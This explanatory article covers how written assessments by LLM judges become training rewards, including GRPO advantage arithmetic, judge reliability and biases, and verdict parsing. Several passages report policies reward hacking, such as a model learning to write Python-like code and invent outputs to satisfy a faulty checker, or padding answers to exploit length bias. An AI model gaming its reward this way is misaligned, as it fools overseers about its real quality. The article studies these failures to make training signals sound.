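# Turning the written judgements of AI judges into reliable training signals

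## What a judge writes and what a training algorithm needs

An AI judge is a language model that assesses the output of another language model. Developers use judges to compare finished models and, increasingly, to train new ones. The judge reads an answer and writes an assessment, mostly in prose. A program then converts the assessment into a signal, nearly always a number or a choice between two answers, which is used in training to make similar answers more or less likely.

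*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists an economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American war. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI and popular anger at the monarchy. The judge writes that both answers are factually correct, that A has the better structure because it sets out several connected causes, and that A is the better choice.

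The training algorithm needs a number for each answer, and the judge's text doesn't supply one. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B would record the winner, but it would also give the lowest possible mark to an answer the judge called correct. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 may be closer to what the judge meant, but another reader might choose 0.8 and 0.3. With any of these rewards, the remark about structure is lost. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the general trade-off between yes-or-no checklists, which are easy to add up but coarse, and free-text critiques, which are expressive but hard to turn into a number.

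The verdict is the part of the judge's output that states its decision, here the choice of A. The critique, which some papers call a rationale, is the part that gives the judge's reasons. The policy is the model being trained, whose answers the judge reads. The reward is the number the training algorithm receives for one answer.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, something scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. The policy learns from these scores rather than by copying correct answers. For a language model, one round goes as follows.

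1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. They differ because the model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Together they form a group.
2. A checker, a judge or a reward model gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so.

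The usual algorithm in recent work on judges is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

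The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 away from it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is also 0.5 here. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the algorithm makes a sound paragraph less likely if it appears in a bad answer. The algorithm limits each step by capping how much credit it gives for changing an answer's probability, and by adding a penalty (the KL term) for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

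Now suppose all four answers earn 1. Every reward equals the mean, so the standard deviation is zero. Implementations such as the one in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0. The prompt then produces no update, apart from the effect of the drift penalty. The same happens when all four answers earn 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that when most answers in a group share a score, the group's contribution shrinks towards zero, however many of the answers were wrong.

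In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used the known success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be unanimous, either all right or all wrong. Unanimous groups are most common for hard and easy prompts. They make up about two thirds of groups when the policy succeeds 5% of the time, but fewer than 1% when it succeeds half the time. Bay and Yearick also proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of a group's rewards sets the strength of the whole update. It is 0.5, the maximum, when the answers split evenly and 0.33 when one in eight is right.

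The formula treats a judge's numbers in a way that is easy to overlook, and a few more cases bring it out.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.8025 | 0.004 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
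| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A judge that is too generous to every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the mean absorbs the error. But a difference of one hundredth, which may be nothing more than noise in the judge's scoring, moves the policy as hard as the difference between perfect and worthless. (A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and there the size of the gap does count.)

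If the two French Revolution answers are the only ones in the group, rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same advantages, +1 and −1, as rewards of 0.9 and 0.7. The choice of rewards starts to matter when the group includes a third answer with a reward of 0.8. If the first two rewards are 1 and 0, the third answer gets an advantage of +0.46 and the policy becomes more likely to write something like it, but if they are 0.9 and 0.7, its advantage is 0.

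### Preference pairs

Other training methods use preference pairs instead of rewards. Each pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. A judge's verdict that A beats B is already almost in this form, and a pair of scores converts just as easily, since the answer with the higher score is the preferred one.

Developers use such pairs in two ways. The first is to train a separate model that scores answers. The standard training objective, named after Bradley and Terry, computes a loss (an error for training to reduce) from the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, the objective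 constrains only differences between scores, so a score of 3 from such a model means nothing without another score to compare it with. The second way, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the scoring model and adjusts the policy itself to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the policy.

For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 compare the answers in each pair four times, randomising their order, and averaged the four scores. They kept a pair only if the scores of its two answers differed by more than 1, and they balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the set. Each pair recorded only which answer was preferred, so the reward model was not trained on the size of the margin or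 on any reasons the judge gave.

### Where rewards come from

A rule can supply the reward for some tasks. During DeepSeek-R1's training, a program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and a compiler ran submitted code against test cases. DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task.

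No such rule exists for an explanation of the French Revolution, or for a message to a friend who has lost his job. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about medical and scientific questions, where a good answer has to satisfy several requirements and there may be no single correct text to compare it with. Something has to assess these answers, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the training signal then depends heavily on the quality of the assessor. Three kinds of assessor are in common use.

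A scalar reward model outputs a number and no text. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's next-token prediction layer with a layer that outputs a single value, then training the model on preference pairs. It is quick to run, but there is no written reasoning to inspect.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that is given instructions but no further training for the job. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a baseline judge of this kind. It rated each answer from 1 to 10, and they rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1 to use as the reward. With the prompted judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), an answer's reward is 1 if a program finds a "Yes" in the judge's reply and 0 otherwise.

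A generative reward model is a judge trained to write a critique and then a verdict that serves as a reward. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant training method. The judge is given a prompt and two answers, one already labelled as better. It writes its reasoning and names a winner, and it receives a reward of 1 if the winner matches the label and 0 if not. A GRPO-type algorithm then uses these rewards to update the judge, so the judge is itself a policy during this phase. The reward does not use explanations of why one answer is better, even when the training data include them.

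The last two kinds overlap, and Liu and colleagues class prompted judges as generative reward models too. They read the existing comparisons as showing that models that write before they score typically do better on reasoning tasks than scalar models built on the same base, most clearly when picking the best of several answers. The models that write first are also slower. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading developer, nonetheless replaced scalar reward models with a generative one for tasks that are hard to verify, using the same network as policy and judge.

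Judges of either kind can work pointwise, assessing one answer alone, or pairwise, comparing two. GRPO needs a reward for every answer. A pointwise judge supplies these rewards directly, so sixteen answers take sixteen calls. Comparing every pair among sixteen answers would take 120 calls, and the wins and losses would still have to be converted into rewards. However, a pairwise judge can compare the two answers directly and does not have to keep to a consistent scale from one call to the next. Scalar reward models combine the two approaches, since they typically learn from pairs and then score single answers.

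### From human labels to model judges

Learning from comparisons began with human judges. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, and others later applied the method to summarising text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general instructions at OpenAI. A team of 40 contractors labelled the data, a reward model learned to predict which outputs they would prefer, and PPO trained the policy on the reward model's scores. At the end of the same year Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced part of the human work at Anthropic with a language model that read two answers and chose the less harmful one according to a written principle. They trained the reward model on those choices and on human labels for helpfulness.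 The judge could reason in writing before it chose, but only its preference went into the reward model's training data. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) then used the policy itself as the judge, scoring its own answers out of 5. By 2025 Gunjal and colleagues were using a judge's assessments directly in GRPO, without a reward model.

### Between the judgement and the update

A written judgement can go wrong at five stages before it becomes a training update. First, the judge may reason badly. The judge of the French Revolution answers picked the right winner for a poor reason. It called both answers factually correct, but a human reviewer found historical inaccuracies in B. Second, the response format may not let the judge express its view. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that answer true or false with judges that give a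 score from 0 to 10. A judge limited to true or false cannot record that an answer mostly meets a requirement. Third, a program has to extract the verdict from the text. If only a recognisable "Yes" earns 1, a good answer loses its reward whether the judge's reply is garbled or mistaken. Fourth, when there are several verdicts, from different judges or on the separate criteria of a rubric, someone must decide how to combine them into one reward. Fifth, training moves the policy towards whatever raises the reward, which may not be quality. DeepSeek's researchers used preference-based rewards in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

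## What makes a training signal reliable, and why free text makes it harder

Researchers who call a judge reliable may mean that it is usually right, that it merely gives the same verdict when they ask again, or that its verdict doesn't change when they reword the prompt. For training, it also matters whether the rewards distinguish between answers in a group and whether a score of 7 means the same thing on different prompts. A judge can do well on any one of these criteria and badly on the rest.

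### Accuracy and repeatability

A judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with the correct verdict. Open-ended answers rarely have an answer key, so researchers substitute human labels or, as Zhang and colleagues did, the majority verdict of three stronger models. Accuracy alone can mislead. If nine in ten answers are bad, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but it gives every answer the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from it. The true-positive rate (the share of good answers the judge accepts) and the false-positive rate (the share of bad answers it accepts) are more informative. Both are zero for the judge that rejects everything.

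A separate problem is that judges sample their words at random, as policies do, so two identical calls can end in different verdicts. One way to measure repeatability is to call the judge five times and compare all ten pairs of verdicts; if the verdicts split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree. Another measure is the flip rate, the share of calls that do not return the most common verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, and found a mean flip rate of 13.6%. Most questions had lower flip rates than that, but 28% had rates above 20%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model take the most probable token each time, reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which makes flips more likely, but the answers in a GRPO group all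 come from one policy and are often close in quality too.

A judge's repeatability depends heavily on what it assesses. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured agreement across three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, with 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of varied questions that includes writing and role-play, Llama 3.1 reached 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 0.507. In *ListQA* (2026), the judge GPT-OSS-120B graded lists of facts and gave 86% to 90% of samples exactly the same score in all five runs. The measures and judges differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but we would expect checking facts to leave less room for scores to vary than rating a story.

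### Robustness, resolution and comparability

Yagubyan also rewrote the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Some of those changes may be sampling noise on questions where the judge was almost evenly split. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge a conservative, a neutral and a permissive rule and counted the verdicts that stayed the same under all three. A verdict that changes between rules may only mean that the answer is borderline. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first checks whether a judge's ratings behave consistently across wordings, which requires no human labels, and then compares them with human ratings. Developers normally keep one wording throughout training, so a judge that is sensitive to wording adds no visible noise, but another equally reasonable prompt would have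 trained a different policy.

Resolution is the ability to tell answers apart. One measure of it is the tie rate, the share of answer pairs with equal rewards. Zhang and colleagues give an example with eight answers, six of which earn 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Eight answers make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, of which 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 are tied, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. A second measure is the share of groups that give no training signal because every answer has the same reward. The example group does give a signal. Its mean reward is 0.675 and its standard deviation is 0.263, so the six tied answers each get an advantage of +0.47, the next gets −0.28 and the worst gets −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but learns nothing about which of the six is best.

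Coarse scales are one cause of ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's scores from 1 to 5 with the same judge's direct comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two conflicted for 23.32% of pairs, counting cases in which the scores were equal but the comparison picked a winner. The comparisons also contradicted each other in 15.22% of the small sets of answers examined. In these sets, the judge's preferences formed a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or it called A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Finer scores remove ties, but that only helps if the extra digits aren't just noise.

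The last property, comparability across prompts, matters less for GRPO than for other uses, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. It becomes important when a developer discards every answer that scores below a fixed threshold, such as 5, or treats a rising average score as progress while the mix of prompts changes.

### Scalar reward models on the same measures

| Property | Scalar reward model | Judge that writes its assessment |
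|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Often drops on unfamiliar subjects and formats | Depends on the judge's reasoning; a new criterion can go in the prompt |
| Repeatability | The same input gives the same number | Sampling changes some verdicts |
| Robustness to wording | Usually has no instructions to reword | A rewording can change the verdict |
| Resolution | Fine-grained, with few exact ties | Often yes or no, or a whole number |
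| Comparability across prompts | Training on pairs does not fix it | Scores drift unless the prompt defines them |

The scalar model is more repeatable than a judge and has finer resolution. Its scores are no more comparable than a judge's, because training on pairs constrains only the differences between scores.

It is less clear whether scalar reward models or judges are more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that many reward models, especially scalar ones, do worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from their training data. To add a new criterion, a developer has to collect new preference pairs and retrain a scalar model, but can add a sentence to a judge's prompt. Scalar models can also learn surface features that happened to accompany preferred answers, and they give no reasons that might expose the mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026),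 a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes a related problem with a model that scores reasoning step by step. When researchers rephrased the answers of a policy trained against this model, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared.

Superficial cues can still fool judges that write out their reasoning. In a mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models that write before they judge were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while models that output a decision directly held up well. Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. One language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In a different test, a scalar model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

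Free text also adds a source of error that a scalar model doesn't have, because a program must find the verdict in the text. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this as part of reliability and records whether the program could read each verdict and what it did when it couldn't. Suppose 5% of the judge's replies are unreadable, whatever the answer being judged, and each scores 0. A true-positive rate of 0.9 falls to 0.855 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 to 0.285, so the gap between them shrinks only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.57. But if long answers cause most of the unreadable replies, the policy learns to write short ones.

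### How a judge's mistakes enter the update

The effect on learning can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose that an answer is either good (q = 1) or bad (q = 0), and that the judge gives a reward of 1 or 0. Call its true-positive rate t and its false-positive rate f. A good answer earns 1 with probability t and a bad one with probability f, so

expected reward = t × q + f × (1 − q) = f + (t − f) × q

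With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a bad answer earns 0.3 on average and a good one 0.9. The first f in the formula is a bonus that every answer receives, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The reward gap between good and bad answers shrinks to 0.6 of its full size. As long as t exceeds f, good answers earn more on average, so the policy moves in the right direction. If t equals f, the reward carries no information about quality, and if t is below f, training favours bad answers.

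Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* by flipping rewards at chosen rates while training a small Qwen model to write Python. Accuracy rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, the size of a positive gap determines how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. But real runs stop after a fixed amount of training and often penalize drifting from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi report a study with both conditions in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may have come from the researchers' decision to leave out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each step.

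If t and f are known, the formula also gives a correction, which is to replace each reward r with (r − f) ÷ (t − f). For the judge above, a 1 becomes 1.17 and a 0 becomes −0.5, so a good answer earns 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average and a bad one earns 0. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this rescaling, so the correction has to be applied after that division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two rates from a small labelled set and corrects for them. In one test on programming problems, a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 9.01% to 10.50%, but a small Llama model's rose only from 8.55% to 8.68%. The method's weak point is its assumption that errors depend only on whether the answer is good.

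### Errors that depend on a feature of the answer

Now suppose the judge accepts 20% of short wrong answers, 50% of long wrong answers, and 90% of right answers of either length. A wrong answer then gains 0.3 in expected reward from length alone. If the policy writes only short answers and is right 10% of the time, doubling its success rate to 20% raises its average reward by 0.07. Making every answer long, with no gain in accuracy, raises it by 0.27. Once every answer is long, the gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.4, which weakens the incentive to be right.

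The true-positive rate can depend on a feature as well. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) examined an exact-match checker on mathematics problems in several languages. The checker almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it could reject right ones at different rates in different languages. The policy then learns to avoid the formatting it tends to use in the languages where the checker rejects right answers most often.

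Calling the judge several times and averaging the verdicts reduces the random error but not the 0.3 gap between long and short wrong answers. For a long wrong answer, a single verdict is 1 or 0 with equal probability and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 16 independent verdicts reduces this to 0.125, but the average still centres on 0.5, compared with 0.2 for a short wrong answer.

GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the average difference in advantage in two large groups. In the first, half the answers are good and the judge has no length bias, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. In the second, every answer is wrong, half are long, and the judge has the length bias.

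| Calls averaged per answer | Lead of good answers over bad | Lead of long wrong answers over short wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| No limit | 2 | 2 |

As the noise averages out, the standard deviation falls, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining difference. This restores the unbiased judge's signal to full strength, but it also makes length count as much for the biased judge as correctness would for a perfect one. A perfect judge would have given the second group no update because every answer in it is wrong, which is common on hard prompts. Without the division, the bias would stay at 0.3 however many calls the developer made.

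All this assumes that errors vary from call to call. If f is 0.3 because the judge accepts the same 30% of bad answers every time, a hundred calls are no better than one. A scalar reward model always has this problem. It gives the same prompt and answer the same score every time, so all of its error is tied to features of the prompt or the answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, also makes the kind of error matter. Rad and colleagues showed that good answers then lead bad ones by (t − f) ÷ σ on average. For example, if the policy gets a prompt right 20% of the time, a strict judge that accepts 30% of good answers and no bad ones gives σ = 0.24 and a lead of 1.26. A lenient judge that accepts every good answer and 70% of bad ones has the same t − f of 0.3, but gives σ = 0.43 and a lead of 0.70. In groups of eight the leads are closer, at 0.73 and 0.61, because the strict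 judge often rejects all eight answers. In Rad and colleagues' coding runs with t − f at 0.3, the policy also did better under strict judging, reaching 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, against 20.8% with clean rewards. On prompts that the policy usually gets right, the formula gives the lenient judge the larger lead.

### Random and systematic errors in training runs

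*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the difference between random and systematic errors. The researchers trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, deliberately adding faults to a correct checker. With clean rewards, a small Qwen model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the model still reached 82.2%. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it was 0.6%. In the "python" case, the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the output, rather than just insert the word.

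Egashira and colleagues explain the contrast by how answers containing the trigger would have scored with a correct checker. Rewarding the trigger did limited harm if those answers would have scored above average, but performance collapsed if they would have scored below average and the trigger was common at the start. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only half the time, the model didn't exploit it and training was close to normal. This is one reason not to treat repeatability as good in itself.

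They also tested a faulty checker that accepted wrong answers if their length fell within a set interval. In most settings this only delayed learning. It did more damage when the interval was wide or lay near 300 tokens, roughly the length the model settled on with clean rewards. So the worked example above overstates the danger if the rewarded length is hard for the model to reach. A general preference for longer answers may be easier to exploit than an interval, because each extra sentence moves the answer in the rewarded direction.

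Naturally occurring faults can be less harmful than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used programming tests that let some wrong programs through, and found in three model families that training did not make such programs more common. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also studied coding. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Flips within a group may do more damage because they can also increase the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks the remaining signal.

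Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the more optimistic results. They found that an earlier data set of supposedly wrong reference answers contained many correct ones. When they used a model's own wrong answers as the references, accuracy on mathematics fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose, and corrections of the kind described above failed to help. Gupta and Joshi explain the disagreement by pointing out that one side studied random flips and the other studied mistakes that depend on the question. An LLM judge probably makes both kinds of error, so a good average accuracy doesn't show which result applies to it.

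### Position, length and self-preference

In the best-known judge biases, t and f depend on something other than quality, such as the order of the answers in a pairwise comparison. Of Yagubyan's two judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions (72%), while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. Yagubyan interprets the first result as a preference for whichever answer comes first. However, the paper also uses "A" for one fixed answer in each pair, so part of the 72% may be a real preference for that answer. Position within a rubric can matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that a small judge became more lenient when it assessed all the criteria in one call, especially on those in the early and middle positions.

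Randomising the order of the two answers turns position bias into noise, which averaging can remove. Yagubyan found that 11 calls were enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-call verdict 95% of the time. But that verdict reflects only the judge's own preference. When the same judges rated the two answers separately, the average gaps between the scores were just 0.19 and 0.36 on a 10-point scale, so a stable winner may be barely better than the loser.

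Reordering the answers doesn't correct for length bias, because length is a property of the answer itself. Yagubyan cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which length, formatting and the number of bullet points influenced judges. The size of these effects in current judges is less well documented than the size of position bias.

Self-preference is the tendency of a model to rate its own output too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse. Switching to another judge only partly corrects biases in general, because different judges often make the same mistakes.

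The effect on training depends on what triggers the judge's preference for the policy's writing. If the judge adds the same bonus to everything the policy writes, GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group mean, because the policy wrote every answer in the group. The bonus still distorts preference pairs that compare the policy's answer with a person's or another model's. If the judge instead favors a style it shares with the policy, some answers in a group will have more of that style and get a larger bonus. Subtracting the mean leaves those differences in place, so the policy learns the style, just as it would learn to write longer answers if the judge favored length.

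## Extracting a score or a preference from the judge's output

Before a judge's verdicts can reach the policy, a program has to read them, and the program makes mistakes of its own.

### Asking for a format and parsing the reply

The simplest method is to prompt the judge to write its critique and then end with a line in a fixed format, such as "Score: 4". A program then searches the reply with a regular expression, a pattern that matches certain strings of characters. A pattern that matches the first number in the reply would extract a 5 from "This would earn a 5 if the dates were right. Score: 3". A similar problem arises when a judge compares two answers, because it names both repeatedly as it reasons. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) therefore accepted only explicit phrases such as "the answer is X". In *FairJudge* (2026), the judge divides its reply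 into sections, and the program looks for the decision only under the heading "Judgement".

Extraction patterns can also be too strict. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports five occasions on which a model appeared to perform at or near chance although it was answering correctly. In one case, the scoring program looked for "green" but the model had written "Green". In another, the model used up its eight-token output limit on reasoning, so all ten replies came back empty. The researchers found these faults only by reading the raw output, because a score near chance looks the same whether the model or the program is at fault.

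### Replies without a readable verdict

Some replies contain no verdict, often because the judge has reached its token limit. Villuri and colleagues allowed 500 tokens and retried once with 1,500 if they found no verdict. The retry resolved 95% of Qwen3-8B's failures but only 54% of those of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which often reached the longer limit too. Training can reduce the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut malformed replies from 5–10% to below 1% by training their judges with reinforcement learning.

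The program needs a fallback for the failures that remain. Suppose a group contains two good answers and two bad ones, and the program can't read the judge's reply about one of the good answers. The table shows the advantages each fallback produces.

| Fallback | Affected good answer | Other good answer | Each bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, and succeed | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Drop the answer from the group | no update | +1.41 | −0.71 |
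| Give it 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Give it 0 or 1 at random | +0.21 on average | +1.37 on average | −0.79 on average |

If the judge's reply is unreadable, falling back to a score of 0 makes the policy less likely to write a good answer when the answer being judged was good, but does no harm when it was bad.

On a longer scale, a zero can also distort the advantages of the other answers. Four answers that deserve 5, 5, 4 and 4 out of 5 should get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the 5s becomes a 0, the group's mean falls to 3.25 and the two weaker answers, which should have become less likely, each get an advantage of +0.39.

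If long answers cause most of the unreadable judgements, scoring those judgements as zero teaches the policy to be brief, but assigning random rewards can teach it to write longer answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and a fifth of its judgements of long answers are unreadable. With random rewards that average 0.5, a long good answer earns 0.82 on average instead of 0.9, while a long bad one earns 0.34 instead of 0.3. On hard prompts, where most answers are bad, the policy therefore learns to write answers too long for the judge to finish assessing.

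Dropping the answer avoids both distortions, but the policy then learns nothing from the answers that cause the most failures. Retrying requires extra calls, and under a token limit it selects for critiques short enough to finish.

One way to measure the fallback's effect is to compute the result under the opposite rule. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) accepts a solution to a mathematics problem only if a majority of its judgements are approvals, and a judgement that runs out of tokens cannot count as one. A solution can therefore fail without any judge having rejected it. The paper also recalculates its results with every unfinished judgement counted as an approval, and the difference gives an upper limit on the effect of the token budget. A developer could do the same with rewards and count how many advantages change sign.

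A penalty makes more sense when it falls on the model that caused the failure. In its experiments, *RankBuffer* (2026) gives the policy −1 for an empty answer, which is reasonable because the policy wrote that answer. It would be wrong to give the policy −1 when the judge runs out of tokens, because the policy didn't cause that failure.

### Constraining the output

Constrained decoding prevents malformed replies. As the judge writes, the program blocks every token that would break a schema, a description of the permitted output. A schema might require a text field for the critique followed by a whole number from 1 to 5. The order of the fields matters because a critique written after the score cannot influence it.

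A schema guarantees a valid verdict even when the judge would otherwise have begun with something else. The form of constraint that needs the least compute skips the critique. The program looks at the probabilities for the judge's first token and takes the likelier of the two permitted letters. Villuri and colleagues compared this forced reading with ordinary generation for five small open models, which they told to answer with exactly one character. On difficult technical questions, the three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict for between 12% and 49% of answer pairs. On these pairs, the forced reading nearly always picked whichever answer came first. Swapping the order changed which answer won for 89.7% of them under the forced reading, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its reply.

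This was hard to detect from accuracy, which differed by less than one point between the two methods in seven of the ten conditions, because the judges were close to chance on these pairs under either method. Changing the answers' labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 made Qwen3-8B begin with a verdict more often, on 68% of pairs instead of 51%.

Villuri and colleagues suggest using the judge's first token when it is a verdict and letting the judge write a full reply when it isn't. This reduced full replies by 85.5%. Some error remains, since in up to 5.5% of the pairs checked, judges opened with one letter and then argued for the other.

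Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a similar failure when a prompt contains two instructions. They asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, and permitted only the forecasts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question along with the question's own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. The scoring program ignored the letter, rescaled the numbers' probabilities to add up to 1, and returned an ordinary-looking forecast.

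Guo and colleagues found that, across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating readers who were right from readers who were wrong. The AUC, which is the probability that a right case gets a higher score than a wrong one, was 0.49. It rose to 0.62 when they began the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about". Working judges use the same design. In the evaluation toolkit OpenCompass, 27 of 131 judge configurations quote a lettered question and then take the first A or B in the judge's reply.

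A quick check is to add up the probabilities of the permitted options before rescaling them. If the total is below one half, the model was probably about to write something else. A low total is a warning, but the rescaled probabilities can still be informative. In a second test, the rescaled probabilities of "True" and "False" gave AUCs of 0.66 and 0.86, although their combined probability before rescaling was typically below one in ten million.

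Scores with more than one digit can also be misread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a Qwen judge to rate answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which was low if the answer endorsed harm. One way to get a fine-grained rating was to average the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities for the next token. This assumed that every score was a single token, but the judge wrote its scores one digit at a time, so the method captured only the first digit and read 85 as 8. All the coherence scores fell into single digits, and the study's rule that an answer needed at least 50 rejected every answer without raising an error.

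A readout that takes only the first token of a score can turn a perfect 100 into a 1 while leaving a 9 as it was. Nadaf caught this fault in a check before scoring began, but in training it could have reversed the order of a group. Some tokenisers cause a worse problem by starting every number with the same space token, so the first token can't distinguish one score from another.

Nadaf's solution was a schema that made the judge write the whole number, but this produced coarser scores. Across 2,100 answers from one model, the alignment ratings took only ten values, all multiples of five, and more than four fifths of them were 20 or 30. The study counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30, so the misalignment rate was close to the share of answers rated 20. Another solution is to multiply the probabilities of successive digits. The probability of 85 is then the probability of an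 8 times the probability that a 5 follows it. This preserves the judge's uncertainty but takes more computation.

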